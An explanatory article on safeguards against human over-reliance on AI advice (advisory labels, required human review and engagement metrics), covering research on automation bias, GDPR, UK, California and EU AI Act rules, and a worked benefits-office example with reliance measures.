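# Advisory labels, required human review and engagement metrics as safeguards against over-reliance on AI advice

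## What over-reliance on AI advice is and which safeguards are meant to prevent it

Over-reliance on AI advice means accepting a wrong recommendation when one could have noticed the error or decided better alone. For example, a radiologist drops a correct reading of a scan because the software marked a different spot, or a programmer accepts suggested code with a security hole that she knows how to recognise. In both cases, an organisation has provided an AI system for advice but left the decision, at least formally, to the professional. Organisations that use AI this way in medicine, recruitment, insurance, law, public administration and software commonly have three safeguards. They state that the AI's output is only advice, require a person to review it before anyone acts on it, and measure whether that person examined it. Researchers, regulators and managers disagree about how much protection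 these safeguards give.

### Relying too much and too little

The reviewer, meaning the practitioner who must accept, change or reject the AI's recommendation, can go wrong in two directions. Besides over-reliance there is under-reliance, the rejection of advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, set out the possibilities in a two-by-two table, which in simplified form looks like this:

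| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance, if the reviewer could have noticed or done better alone | Appropriate reliance |

Under-reliance on AI advice also occurs. In the question-answering experiment behind *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct AI advice, and let the AI mislead them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The two percentages have different bases, so they do not show which mistake lost the teams more answers. A safeguard that only made those teams more suspicious of the AI could still easily have lost them more correct answers than it saved.

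The table also classifies reliance in hindsight. Fok and Weld (2023) observe in *In Search of Verifiability* that appropriate reliance has no settled definition, and Passi and colleagues repeat their example of a case where the usual definition gives the wrong result. Suppose a person has been right 60% of the time at some task, and the AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure, it is sensible for her to take the AI's advice. But on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, a scorer who looks only at outcomes will count her as over-reliant. The alternative is to judge her strategy by whether she could expect the AI to do better than she would. If a reviewer accepts an error that nobody in that position could have spotted, the failure is that of the AI, or of whoever bought it, and more diligence would not have prevented it.

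A count of accepted and rejected advice also doesn't show whether the advice changed anyone's decision. Suppose a caseworker would have wrongly refused a claim anyway, and she accepts an AI recommendation to refuse it. She has made a mistake, but not by deferring to the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 empirical papers and found that researchers were split on whether to count such cases as over-reliance. Ten papers used a definition that includes them, and ten used one that excludes them because it covers only people who at first disagreed with the AI. To tell whether a person deferred, researchers need a record of what she thought before she saw the advice, which a log that starts when the recommendation appears doesn't contain.

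In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated percentages of tumour cells, once alone and once with AI support. They did better overall with the AI, but they also abandoned their own correct judgements for incorrect advice at a rate of 7%. Withdrawing the tool to prevent those errors would have reduced overall accuracy.

The table omits one response that is sometimes the right one, which is for the reviewer to say that the file does not settle the matter and ask for more information. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. When AI advice was available, hardly anyone declined. Participants with AI advice were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice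 as confident. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong, so the results show how wrong advice affects people's willingness to decline, not whether AI advice helps overall.

Much over-reliance on AI advice comes from what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than the evidence warrants. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that an error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the machine's suggestion was available. They describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of these pilots did so even though their instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

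Jovchevski and colleagues separate a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. They exclude errors by people whose workload was unreasonable. Requiring reviewers to open the file can correct the weak form, but it does little for someone who sees the discrepancy and concludes that the computer must know better. When the workload is the problem, no instruction to the reviewer will help much.

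### Where the concern came from

The worry about over-reliance is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial control rooms and cockpits. Designers who thought the human operator unreliable had automated what they could and left the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it failed. Both jobs get harder as the automation improves. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become an inexperienced one by the time something unusual goes wrong and she has to step in. Monitoring is difficult too, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the job, a human has no clear basis for judging the computer's decisions. Bainbridge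 called judging them "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training the people who hardly ever have to intervene.

Bainbridge also discussed two remedies that seem similar to today's safeguards. Plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Others proposed giving operators more events to respond to. She warned against using artificial computer failures for this, because operators would then stop trusting the computer.

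In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is operators' voluntary switching of automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on it, and disuse is neglect of it, which they blamed mostly on false alarms. Abuse is the automation of a task by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on human performance. They thought abuse could lead to both misuse and disuse.

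People can misuse an aid and still benefit from it. In an experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students flew a simulator, half of them with a computerised aid that announced events and recommended actions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments could not. When the instruments contradicted the aid's directive, students followed the directive an average of 3.92 times out of six. When the aid failed to announce an event, they missed an average of 2.44 events out of six, while students without the aid missed 0.18. Psychologists call these commission errors and omission errors, respectively. Yet students with the aid got 88.67 of 100 events right, compared with 83.68 for the others. Students with the aid also underestimated it, believing its directives were about 82% accurate when the true figure was 94%. This is a good reason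 to distinguish over-reliance, a behaviour, from trust, a feeling, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) does.

Banks now face the problem that Bainbridge found in control rooms. In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reported in June that bank leaders were starting to worry about inattentive staff who overlook the mistakes of models that are usually right.

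### The three safeguards

An advisory label is a policy statement, notice or disclaimer that an AI output is advice, not a decision. It may be a sentence in the staff handbook or a line above the score on the screen. It is meant to address an institutional failure in which staff come to treat the output as the decision and nobody feels entitled to depart from it. Ibrahim and colleagues list organisations' treatment of AI systems as authoritative among the causes of over-reliance, because it leads users to conclude that oversight is impossible or unnecessary. By using a label, the organisation assigns that authority to a person instead of the system.

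Required review is a rule that a person must examine an AI output before anyone acts on it. It is meant to stop a wrong recommendation from leading to a refused claim or a wrong dose without anyone having looked at it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, comes close to such a rule by requiring developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The Act also mentions automation bias and obliges developers to enable awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this is enough, because the bias also arises from design and from the context in which people work, and a duty that falls mainly on developers does not adequately address either. Some legal tests go further and require meaningful human involvement, which means that the person really influenced the decision and had the authority and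 competence to change it.

An engagement metric is a measurement meant to show whether a reviewer really considered the AI's recommendation, such as the minutes spent on a file or the share of recommendations that reviewers change. It is meant to detect rubber-stamping, the approval of an output without examining it, which a log of approvals can't distinguish from careful review. Some employers in Colorado will soon need evidence that the human review of an AI score was real, as Staney explains in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations of the AI's output often fail to reduce automation bias, and that the user's own engagement is the most promising place to intervene.

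The safeguards depend on one another. The label assigns the decision to a person, the review rule requires that person to examine the case, and the metric tracks whether they did. Without the review rule, the person who officially decides may never open the file. Without the metric, the organisation's only evidence of a review is the reviewer's click. A metric alone is not much use if staff believe they may not contradict the system, since they can spend ten minutes on every file and still approve everything. Even a flawless metric would show only that the reviewer had considered the case, whereas the claimant wants a correct decision.

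### A benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend yes or no on each application, and receives 1,000 recommendations a month. A notice on the screen labels each recommendation as advisory. A caseworker must confirm or reverse it before the letter goes out, and the software records her decision and how long she took. Fifty of the recommendations are wrong. The caseworkers override 40 recommendations, correcting 30 errors and reversing 10 recommendations that were sound.

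| | Caseworker accepts | Caseworker overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | 940 | 10 | 950 |
| **AI is wrong** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

Review reduces the number of wrong decisions the office sends out from 50 to 30 a month. Those 30 are the 20 errors that the caseworkers missed and the 10 that they introduced. This reduction takes 1,000 examinations.

In daily work the office sees only the bottom row. To fill in the others, somebody has to establish the right answer in each case through an appeal or an audit. Raees and Papangelis similarly criticize experiments that report how often people agree with an AI, because that rate does not show whether the agreement was appropriate. Not all of the 20 missed errors are over-reliance, either. The caseworker could have noticed an error if a payslip in the file contradicted the AI, but not if the employer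 had reported a false income and nothing in the file revealed it.

These figures are invented, and the 60% of errors that the caseworkers correct may be too high. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without explanations and 37.7% of the time when it came with them. At a rate of 40%, the caseworkers would correct 20 errors. If they still reversed 10 sound recommendations, the office would have 40 wrong decisions instead of 30.

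People tend to take one of four views of such an office. Some rely on the notice and the required review to keep a responsible person in charge of every decision. Others would keep both but also measure whether caseworkers engage. Critics think the arrangement gives false assurance. A fourth group would redesign the work so that caseworkers review fewer files under better conditions. The four groups disagree about whether labels change what people do, whether required reviewers catch the AI's errors, whether the metrics show real engagement, and what happens once managers start judging caseworkers by those metrics.

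## The case for declaring AI output advisory and requiring human review

Many organisations label AI output as advisory and require human review because they think a person should answer for any decision that seriously affects someone else. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 extended the principle beyond the courts, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has included the principle since 2018. Data protection regulators, professional bodies and AI companies now defend versions of the same view.

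### What a person adds

A reviewer may have information that the system lacks. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives several examples. An algorithm flags an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud, and a person sees at once that somebody misplaced a comma. An algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from an empty address field, and a person knows the applicant has a protected address. A warehouse worker's late arrival counts against him until a manager notices he had a dentist's appointment.

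The argument for human review holds even if caseworkers are less accurate than the AI overall, because the two tend to make different mistakes. In the benefits office the system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a caseworker working alone might well do worse, but she would probably catch the misplaced comma. The system applies general patterns, while she can consider circumstances that its designers did not foresee. To do that, she needs extra information or discretion, such as another document, permission to telephone the applicant, or the freedom to consider a factor that the software ignores. The Dutch authority warns that if reviewers cannot decide what else is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

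A reviewer can also spot an error that the system keeps repeating. Suppose ten of the office's 50 wrong recommendations each month come from blank address fields. A caseworker who overrides one of these recommendations helps one applicant. If she also reports the cause and the office fixes it, the system makes 40 wrong recommendations a month instead of 50.

Human review also makes someone accountable for the decision. An appeal panel can ask a caseworker why she refused a claim, which documents she read and whether she considered the applicant's letter. Her employer can retrain or dismiss her. Software can generate reasons for its output, but it faces no consequences if they are bad. However, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens does not want organisations to push all the responsibility onto the reviewer, who might then be blamed for a badly designed system she had no part in choosing.

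Human review also gives the applicant someone to appeal to. Where the GDPR allows a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, she has the right to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can tell the reviewer things that a form with fixed fields might not let her say, such as that her employer cut her hours last week or that the income in the file belongs to someone with the same name.

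Supporters of human review can accept that human judgement is often poor, as the Dutch authority does. Reviewers have biases, struggle to weigh many factors at once, and sometimes distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. The authority thinks a machine is well suited to checking whether a job applicant has the minimum years of experience, but that judging the quality of a cover letter generally requires a human. The case for review is therefore stronger when someone has to interpret an unusual situation than when the decision depends on a few recorded facts.

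### What advisory statements do

Many advisory labels are a single line on a screen. American criminal sentencing has produced a much more elaborate one. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not check the score, because the company kept its method secret, and that it rested on data about groups instead of about him. The court allowed judges to go on considering such scores, but only if the report that contained them also gave written cautions:

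- The company treats its method as proprietary and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population.
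- The developers intended the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court also limited how judges could use the score. They could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community. They had to state other reasons that independently supported the sentence.

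These limits make the *Loomis* cautions more than a disclaimer. A caseworker who reads "advisory only" learns that she may disagree with the system but not when she should, whereas the cautions identify where the score is likely to mislead. The judge must also give independent reasons, which an appeal court can examine. Even so, Loomis lost. The sentencing judge explained afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the supreme court accepted this. An outsider can hardly check this claim, because nobody recorded what the judge thought before he saw the score.

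AI companies put similar conditions in their contracts with customers. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, credit, insurance and essential government services. They also forbid tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. For advice and decisions that reach consumers in fields such as law, healthcare and insurance, Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires customers to have a qualified professional review the output before it becomes final and to disclose the use of AI.

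The companies have a good reason to require human review from their customers. A developer can measure how often its model answers medical questions correctly, but it can't tell whether a particular patient left an allergy off the form, while the clinic can ask her. Unlike an on-screen notice, a contract term also lets the company withdraw access from a customer who breaks it. But neither company specifies how long the professional should spend or what she should read, so a cursory review could satisfy the requirement.

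Professional bodies can rely on duties their members already have. A lawyer who signs a brief, for example, vouches for it even if an AI tool wrote the first draft. Under the American Bar Association's July 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, lawyers remain fully responsible for work they produce with such tools, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task.

The effect of a label also depends on what else staff hear about the system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises organisations to check whether people at work describe an algorithm as a highly reliable and crucial part of the process or as support. It also advises against training that presents the algorithm as infallible or better than people. After such training, an advisory label is unlikely to persuade staff otherwise.

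### How the law defines human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation gives refusing an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. European regulators read the article as prohibiting such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive categories of data.

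The article does not define "solely". The test of meaningful human involvement, which a token gesture does not meet, comes from guidelines that the regulators first adopted in 2017. In *Humans in the lead*, a report for London's councils, the law firm Shoosmiths (2026) describes how an Austrian court applied the idea. The court treated five things as evidence that the decisions were not solely automated: advisers trained to make independent assessments, routine human scrutiny of results, record keeping, discussion of outcomes with the people affected, and a right to independent review. The wording of the GDPR may change, since EU governments agreed their position on simplifying data protection law in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

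The United Kingdom has put the regulators' idea into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The article has applied since 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposes five criteria in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

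- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. It rejects occasional spot checks because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or merely typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The ICO does treat a decision as human if software flags an employee's repeated lateness and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO's *Technology* work plan lists the final guidance as due in winter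 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming.

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in rules that will apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

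The California Privacy Protection Agency clarifies what this means in its replies to public comments (*FSOR Appendix B*). Some commenters wanted the definition to require sufficient time and resources as well as authority. The agency declined because a reviewer who must analyse the output already has to devote the necessary time and resources to it. Others wanted to relax the definition so that businesses would need someone equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate" but would not have to review each one. The agency also rejected this, but confirmed that a reviewer need not read all the information in existence about a case.

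Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It does not define when a decision counts as human. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

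These duties have not yet taken effect. The EU postponed them this summer, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or in access to essential services. Systems that are part of regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems already on the market in December 2027 are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities, such as a benefits office, must comply by 2 August 2030.

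| | What the person must do or be able to do | If nobody does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | Review meaningfully, with authority and competence to change the decision | Prohibition, with three exceptions | In force, under revision |
| **UK GDPR, Article 22A** | Be meaningfully involved; five criteria in the ICO's draft | Permission with safeguards; restrictions for sensitive data | In force, guidance not final |
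| **California's rules** | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, have authority to change the decision | Risk assessment, advance notice, rights to opt out and to get access | Duties from January 2027 |
| **AI Act, Articles 14 and 26** | Understand, question, override and stop the system | Breach of the Act | Duties from December 2027 or later |

### The threshold effect

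In the first three rows of the table, the reviewer's involvement helps determine whether the special rules on automated decisions apply. If she is meaningfully involved, those rules don't apply. Otherwise the organisation needs an exception or has to provide safeguards.

Failing to provide human review can lead to a large fine. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine, which Uber has appealed, also covers its failure to inform drivers adequately. The GDPR does not forbid companies from deactivating drivers, and these deactivations would have fallen outside Article 22 if a manager with the power to stop them had properly examined each case first. "These decisions should have been looked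 at first by a human being," said Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, as quoted in Rijo (2026), *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

This incentive is useful to regulators because a company that wants to avoid the restrictions has to employ a competent person and let her decide. Shoosmiths tells London's councils that one important way to stay outside Article 22 is to design significant human involvement into the process. The same incentive can also tempt an organisation to supply just enough involvement to qualify, or to assume without checking that it already does. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the ICO found that many employers had made that assumption about their recruitment software.

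Whether a claimant keeps the protections for automated decisions therefore depends on how human review is defined. A caseworker might glance at a recommendation for 20 seconds and click "confirm". If any click by a person counted as review, the claimant would lose those protections. Under the ICO's criteria, the decision would still be automated because the caseworker did not take the underlying data into account, and the claimant would keep the right to contest it.

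In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited the legal effect of having a person make the final decision. A credit agency calculated scores that companies such as banks used to make their decisions. The court held that the score itself can be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains. The agency therefore can't avoid that classification merely because someone at the bank signs the refusal.

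In the UK, the threshold for meaningful human involvement now has less effect on what is lawful. Organisations may make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. Shoosmiths conclude that public bodies working in the public interest will no longer have the same incentive to involve a person before a decision, although they will still need people to review decisions afterwards. A British benefits office might therefore automate decisions on housing support and offer human review on request, but keep a caseworker on every disability claim because the file contains medical evidence. Ministers can also specify what counts as meaningful involvement, so the definition could change without a new Act of Parliament.

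The AI Act has no comparable exemption for an office that uses AI to profile benefit claimants. The system remains high-risk no matter how carefully a caseworker reviews its output, and the office must provide human oversight.

### A review protocol for the benefits office

Managers need more practical guidance than a legal definition gives, and the Dutch authority has tried to provide it. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the authority published its final guidelines in July 2025 after consulting companies, organisations and experts. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes a framework with four pillars. The March consultation draft also had four parts: the human, technology and design, process, and governance. The draft consists largely of questions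 for managers, which a benefits office could turn into a procedure.

Suppose a cleaner applies for income support. The AI recommends refusal because her tax record shows a monthly income of €2,300, above the limit of €2,000. Her employer has since cut her hours, and her latest payslip shows €1,450.

The office first has to decide which recommendations trigger a review. If it sent caseworkers only the cases where the system was uncertain, it might miss the cleaner's case, because the system could be confident about an outdated number. Awarding or refusing a benefit changes someone's legal rights, so an office that wants to stay outside the rules on automated decisions should review every recommendation. For systems that select people for further investigation, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, which keeps reviewers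 from assuming that everyone they see is a suspect.

The next choice is who should review the output. The Dutch authority asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, whether they know some basic statistics, and whether they understand which data the system uses and how often it is wrong. In the cleaner's case, it would help the reviewer to know that tax records lag behind payslips. If nobody knows both benefits law and the software, the authority suggests that the people who decide claims work in a team with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm.

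People tend to judge later information against an initial reference point, an effect called anchoring, so the first thing the caseworker sees is likely to influence her. The office could therefore show her the application, the payslips and the cleaner's letter before the recommendation, and ask her to note a provisional answer. After she writes "eligible", the screen shows "refuse" and the reason, an income of €2,300 in the tax record, along with the month it refers to. With the two numbers next to each other, she can see the conflict. A red warning with a risk score of 0.8 would be much less helpful. The Dutch authority cautions that a red score can imply fraud where there was none, and that a reviewer cannot tell what a number is based on without context.

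The reviewer also needs time. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum number of minutes, because the right amount depends on the decision and its consequences, but it warns against daily targets. Reviewing the office's 1,000 monthly recommendations takes 200 hours at 12 minutes each, or about 33 hours at two minutes each. If the office has budgeted for 33 hours, nobody will telephone the cleaner's employer, even if the written procedure requires it. The authority cites research on social media moderators who had only a few seconds for each post, and whose presence suggested human control that hardly existed.

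Reviewers may have formal authority to change a result but be unable or reluctant to use it. In one of the Dutch examples, a manager receives a warning about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to correct the system. At Polish employment offices, a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check. Staff rarely went against the algorithm. The benefits office should therefore make overriding a result as easy as accepting it, and tell caseworkers that an honest disagreement will not count against them. It should also give them options beyond yes and no, because they may need to correct the income figure or postpone the decision until the employer confirms the new hours.

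The ICO expects a record of how the person was involved. A useful one would contain the caseworker's provisional answer, the documents she relied on, her final decision and her reasons. She should have to give reasons whether she accepts the recommendation or rejects it. If only overrides need a written explanation, accepting is quicker, which gives a busy caseworker a reason to accept.

For some decisions, one reviewer may not be enough. The AI Act will generally require two people to confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system, such as live face recognition, before anyone acts on it. The Dutch authority recommends sharing decisions partly to spread the mental load. If 200 of the 1,000 applications end in refusal, a second 12-minute review of each refusal would take another 40 hours a month. Second reviews should not be limited to overrides to save time, since that would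 again make disagreeing with the AI more trouble than agreeing with it. The second reviewer should also read the file before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion.

Finally, the caseworker needs a way to report problems that she can't solve in one file. The cleaner gets her benefit, but the same outdated tax records will affect anyone whose income has recently fallen. The office should make one person responsible for receiving such reports, with the power to have the software changed, or switched off until it is. The office should also follow up complaints and objections from applicants, who may notice errors that the caseworkers missed. To check whether reviewers are doing their job, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests counting how often they reject the algorithm's output and occasionally giving them a wrong output on purpose.

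## The case for measuring whether reviewers engage

The record of a review often consists of a name, a time and a click. Suppose two benefits offices follow the same written procedure, and each receives 50 wrong recommendations a month. Caseworkers in the first office correct 30, while caseworkers in the second correct five. Both offices can show an auditor 1,000 completed reviews. People who favour measurement conclude that a rule requiring review is no evidence that people are engaging with the advice until someone measures whether they do. Ghanem (2026) writes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI in software security, that a person who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

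Measurement also helps managers decide what to change. At airport checkpoints, screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and other prohibited items. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more items after ten minutes. Their detection rate fell by 2% and then dropped faster as the shift went on. Managers who know about this decline can shorten sessions at the screen, but they could not detect it from attendance records alone.

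Few organisations have comparable figures for the review of AI output. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review, even in AI companies' own research. They propose oversight metrics to these companies and expect retrospective checks of how well oversight worked to take the most effort.

The available metrics differ mainly in the data they require. Some can be calculated from the software's log alone. Others require a record of what the reviewer thought before she saw the advice, and the most informative require the right answer.

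### Traces of activity

The easiest metrics to collect use what the software already records. The benefits office could log how long a caseworker had a file open, which documents she looked at, whether she edited the draft letter and what reasons she gave. In the cleaner's case, the latest payslip contradicted the tax record that the AI had used. If the log shows that a caseworker confirmed the refusal without opening the payslip, she did not check the income against it. If she did open it, she may still not have read it, so logs are better evidence of a skipped check than of a careful review.

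Review time is hard to interpret on its own, so Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for each decision and tracking the number of cases in the queue. If the median in the benefits office falls from 11 minutes to 3 while the queue grows, the manager probably has a staffing problem that reminding reviewers to be careful won't solve.

Written reasons take longer to assess because somebody has to read them. A reason such as "Income above limit" could come straight from the AI's recommendation, but "Tax record is from before her hours changed, latest payslip is below the limit" shows that the caseworker compared two documents.

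Ordinary dashboards of AI use do not measure whether users scrutinize the AI's advice. Microsoft's Copilot dashboard, according to *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), counts people as active users if they performed one intentional action in the past 28 days. Young proposes a more demanding classification based on the number of weeks someone was active, the share of sessions with at least 12 turns and the rate of successful tasks. In a test on simulated users, this separated two groups of 167 that had looked almost identical on a count of active users. A quarter of one group had progressed to deep use, compared with none of the other. But Young designed the simulated groups and the thresholds together, and describes the thresholds as unvalidated. A caseworker who held long conversations with the system and accepted everything it suggested could also score well.

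Two of Young's design choices are still useful for measuring review. First, the analysis starts from a list of everyone with access, because people who never open the tool don't appear in its log. The benefits office could similarly start from a list of every letter it sent, so that files nobody opened would show up. Second, Young reports results only for groups. Young argues that individual scores would turn the system into surveillance and damage the trust that honest data depends on.

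### Patterns of decision

The simplest pattern is the override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject or change. In the benefits office it is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. This figure alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching the AI's errors, but it becomes more useful once an audit has established that the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, or 50 out of 1,000. Forty overrides can correct at most 40 of those errors, so the caseworkers must be missing at least ten. With an override rate of 1%, they would be missing at least 40. The comparison doesn't show that the caseworkers catch any errors, since all 40 overrides could be mistakes.

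Agreement between reviewers is another pattern. The office might give the same 100 files to two caseworkers, who work separately, and find that they reach the same decision on 92. They could agree this often by chance, without reading any of the files. If each caseworker overrides 4% of recommendations at random, both will accept the same file 92.16% of the time (0.96 × 0.96) and both will override it 0.16% of the time (0.04 × 0.04), so they would agree on about 92 files. It is more informative to take the files that one caseworker overrode and count how many the other overrode too.

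Some advice is a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose an assessor thinks a disabled applicant needs 40 hours of home care a month. The AI suggests 60, and she settles on 55. Researchers measure how far she moved with the weight of advice:

**Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75**

She moved three quarters of the way from her own estimate to the AI's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) explains that a weight of 0 means a person did not revise her estimate and a weight of 1 means she adopted the advice completely. A negative value means she moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means she overshot it. The ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the assessor had started at 58 and still finished at 55, her weight of advice would be −1.5, although her estimate changed by only three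 hours. If she had started at 60, the formula would divide by zero.

If people average two estimates according to how precise they think each one is, a weight of *w* also implies that they consider the advice *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. At 0.75, the assessor treated the AI as three times as precise as herself. Whether she was right depends on how many hours the applicant needs. The advice reduced her error from 18 hours to three if he needs 58 hours, but increased it from two hours to 13 if he needs 42.

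For yes-or-no decisions, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) develops two measures that take the right answer into account. People decide before and after seeing the AI's advice, and the measures count only cases where the first decision differed from the AI's. This excludes advice that merely confirmed what a person already thought.

Suppose the benefits office records provisional answers, and caseworkers at first disagree with the AI in 140 of the 1,000 cases. The following invented figures fit the office's totals:

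| | Caseworker switches to the AI's answer | Caseworker keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| **She was wrong, AI is right** | 90 | 10 |
| **She was right, AI is wrong** | 10 | 30 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the top row in which she switches, and relative self-reliance is the share in the bottom row in which she keeps her answer:

**Relative AI reliance = 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%**

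**Relative self-reliance = 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%**

Ideally, both would be 100%. Someone who always gives in to the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who never listens to it scores the reverse.

The measures leave out the other 860 cases, in which the caseworker agreed with the AI from the start. In ten of these, both were wrong. Caseworkers would therefore have made ten of the 20 AI errors that the office fails to correct even without the AI. The other ten happened because a caseworker abandoned a right answer, and training people to resist the AI could help only with these. Preventing the first ten would require better knowledge of benefits law or a better file.

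*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same pair of measures, along with two that can be calculated without knowing the right answer. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, which is 96% in the office. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, here 100 out of 140, or 71%. Ninety of those 100 switches corrected a mistake, but a manager who saw only the two fractions might suspect that the caseworkers were far too compliant.

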